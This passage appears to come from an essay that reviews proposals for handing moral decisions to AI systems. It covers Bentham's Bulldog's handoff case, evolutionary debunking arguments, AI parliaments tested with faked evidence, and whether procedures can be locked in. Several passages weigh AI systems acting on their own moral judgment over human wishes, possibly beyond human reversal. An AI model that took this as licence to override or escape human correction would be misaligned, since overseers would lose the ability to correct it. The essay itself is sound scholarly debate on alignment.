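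These systems would look for the true moral theory and follow it if there is one. Otherwise they would act on a compromise between the views that people would reach after reflection. A theory that half of humanity would end up believing would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament. Before people hand most decisions to these systems, they should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are better than the best human philosophers, don't want to lock in their current values, and have done well at less important jobs, such as running a company.

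Anthropic has expressed a similar hope for its model, Claude. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the company wants Claude to be good according to a true, universal ethics if one exists. If not, it wants Claude to follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is no such consensus either, it wants Claude to follow the company's stated ideals, as refined by further reflection.

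The case for handoff depends heavily on how bad the alternative is. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between moral theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value, or under 1% of the best. If these guesses are right, even a risky handoff looks attractive. If an unguided future were worth half as much as the best one, people would have much more to lose from a risky handoff.

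People could take the AI systems' advice but keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But a beginner can see that Carlsen wins his games, whereas moral advice has no such clear result to check. Bentham's Bulldog concedes in the essay that moral answers are harder to verify and leaves most of that problem to later instalments.

The essay's safeguards also conflict with its aims. It recommends that people be able to reverse an early handoff through some legal process, but it also predicts that people would ignore the AI systems' most important advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals. If people can take back control, they will probably do so when the systems act on that advice, but if they can't, any mistake in the systems' moral reasoning may be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which people keep the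 solar system and AI systems decide what happens in distant space. That would avoid many quarrels, but people who think the systems are wrong about ethics would still object, because they would be giving up nearly all of the universe.

### When an argument overturns our values

A system that reasons about ethics may come across arguments that human values are badly mistaken. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

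An *evolutionary debunking argument* replaces the pill with evolution. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments challenge a single value, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while others challenge all of morality.

If such an argument is sound, a system that ignores it will keep acting on a mistake. But systems can also find unsound arguments convincing, and experts disagree about nearly all arguments of this kind. For example, a system might correctly conclude that our indifference to animals comes from tribal instincts, and then reject everything else that comes from those instincts, including the special care people have for their friends and families.

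Dale and Saad argue that it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because accepting a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while accepting a sound one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They also doubt that builders could hide such arguments from a very capable system, which would probably find them anyway and might infer from the secrecy that they were good.

One proposal would give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when enough of its members agreed. In one proposed test, researchers would fake evidence for an evolutionary argument against the belief that early death is bad, then ask three versions of GPT-4 to vote on killing an imaginary person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one of them refused. If each had an independent 10% chance of falling for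 the argument, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three did. But three versions of one model may share blind spots, so their errors may not be independent.

Dale and Saad concede that this works only where doing nothing is safe for a while, which isn't true of driving on a motorway and may not be true of farming. If the argument about animals is sound, each year of caution leads to billions of avoidable deaths. Still, a system could explain the argument and wait for people to decide, and they could act on it later. If the system acted on a bad argument, people might not be able to undo the damage.

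This answer doesn't work for arguments against all values at once. If an argument from evolution debunks everything we care about, it also debunks our reasons for being cautious and for asking people first, and there is no better target to switch to.

### Is a fixed procedure any better than fixed values?

| Proposal | What stays fixed | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Present instructions** | Who gives the orders, and the disposition to obey them | The people in charge |
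| **Coherent extrapolated volition** | The first method of extrapolation | The extrapolated volition itself |
| **Long reflection** | The ban on irreversible acts | Whoever enforces the ban |
| **Fair process** | Who takes part and what counts as fair | The participants, if the rules let them |
| **Constructive Alignment** | The baseline and the limits on influence | Designers and institutions |
| **Handoff to reflective AI** | The standards of good reasoning that the systems start with | The systems, and people while they can still reverse the handoff |

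Most of these are procedures rather than lists of values. The advantage of a procedure is that it can lead to conclusions its founders would never have reached. The assembly of ancient Athens could debate and overturn its own decisions, but only adult male citizens could vote in it. If the Athenians had made that procedure permanent, women and slaves would never have had a say. Rules about who takes part and what counts as a good reason also express values, so the objection to fixed values applies to them too.

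Founders who let a procedure amend itself have to decide which amendments to allow. If they allow everything, a long series of small changes can take the procedure anywhere, including wherever an AI system has been nudging people. If they forbid changes to some parts, they lock those parts in. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, but the constitution itself will lapse if the German people freely adopt another one.

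Every constitution so far has also depended on police officers, judges and soldiers who could refuse to enforce it. If AI systems enforced a procedure by themselves, people would lose that power to refuse. How hard a procedure is to change therefore matters as much as which procedure the builders choose. One that living people can replace is much safer than one they can't, even if the permanent one is better designed.

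Keeping the procedure replaceable leaves it open to steering, because whatever lets people correct it also gives an AI system a way to influence it. Stricter rules risk freezing values instead. Dale and Saad want votes among AI systems to block bad changes in values, while Finnveden and colleagues list such votes among the ways an institution could stop its values from ever changing. A rule strict enough to prevent all steering will probably prevent some moral progress as well.

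The choice of procedure would matter much less if every careful procedure eventually led to the same values. Finnveden and colleagues think this might happen if moral realism is true, meaning that moral facts exist whatever anyone thinks. In that case, institutions that allowed open-ended philosophy could not stay locked into different values. Conitzer agrees that moral realism would give people more reason to trust a superintelligence to find the right answer, but adds that they might not like the answer. He asks what they would do if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.
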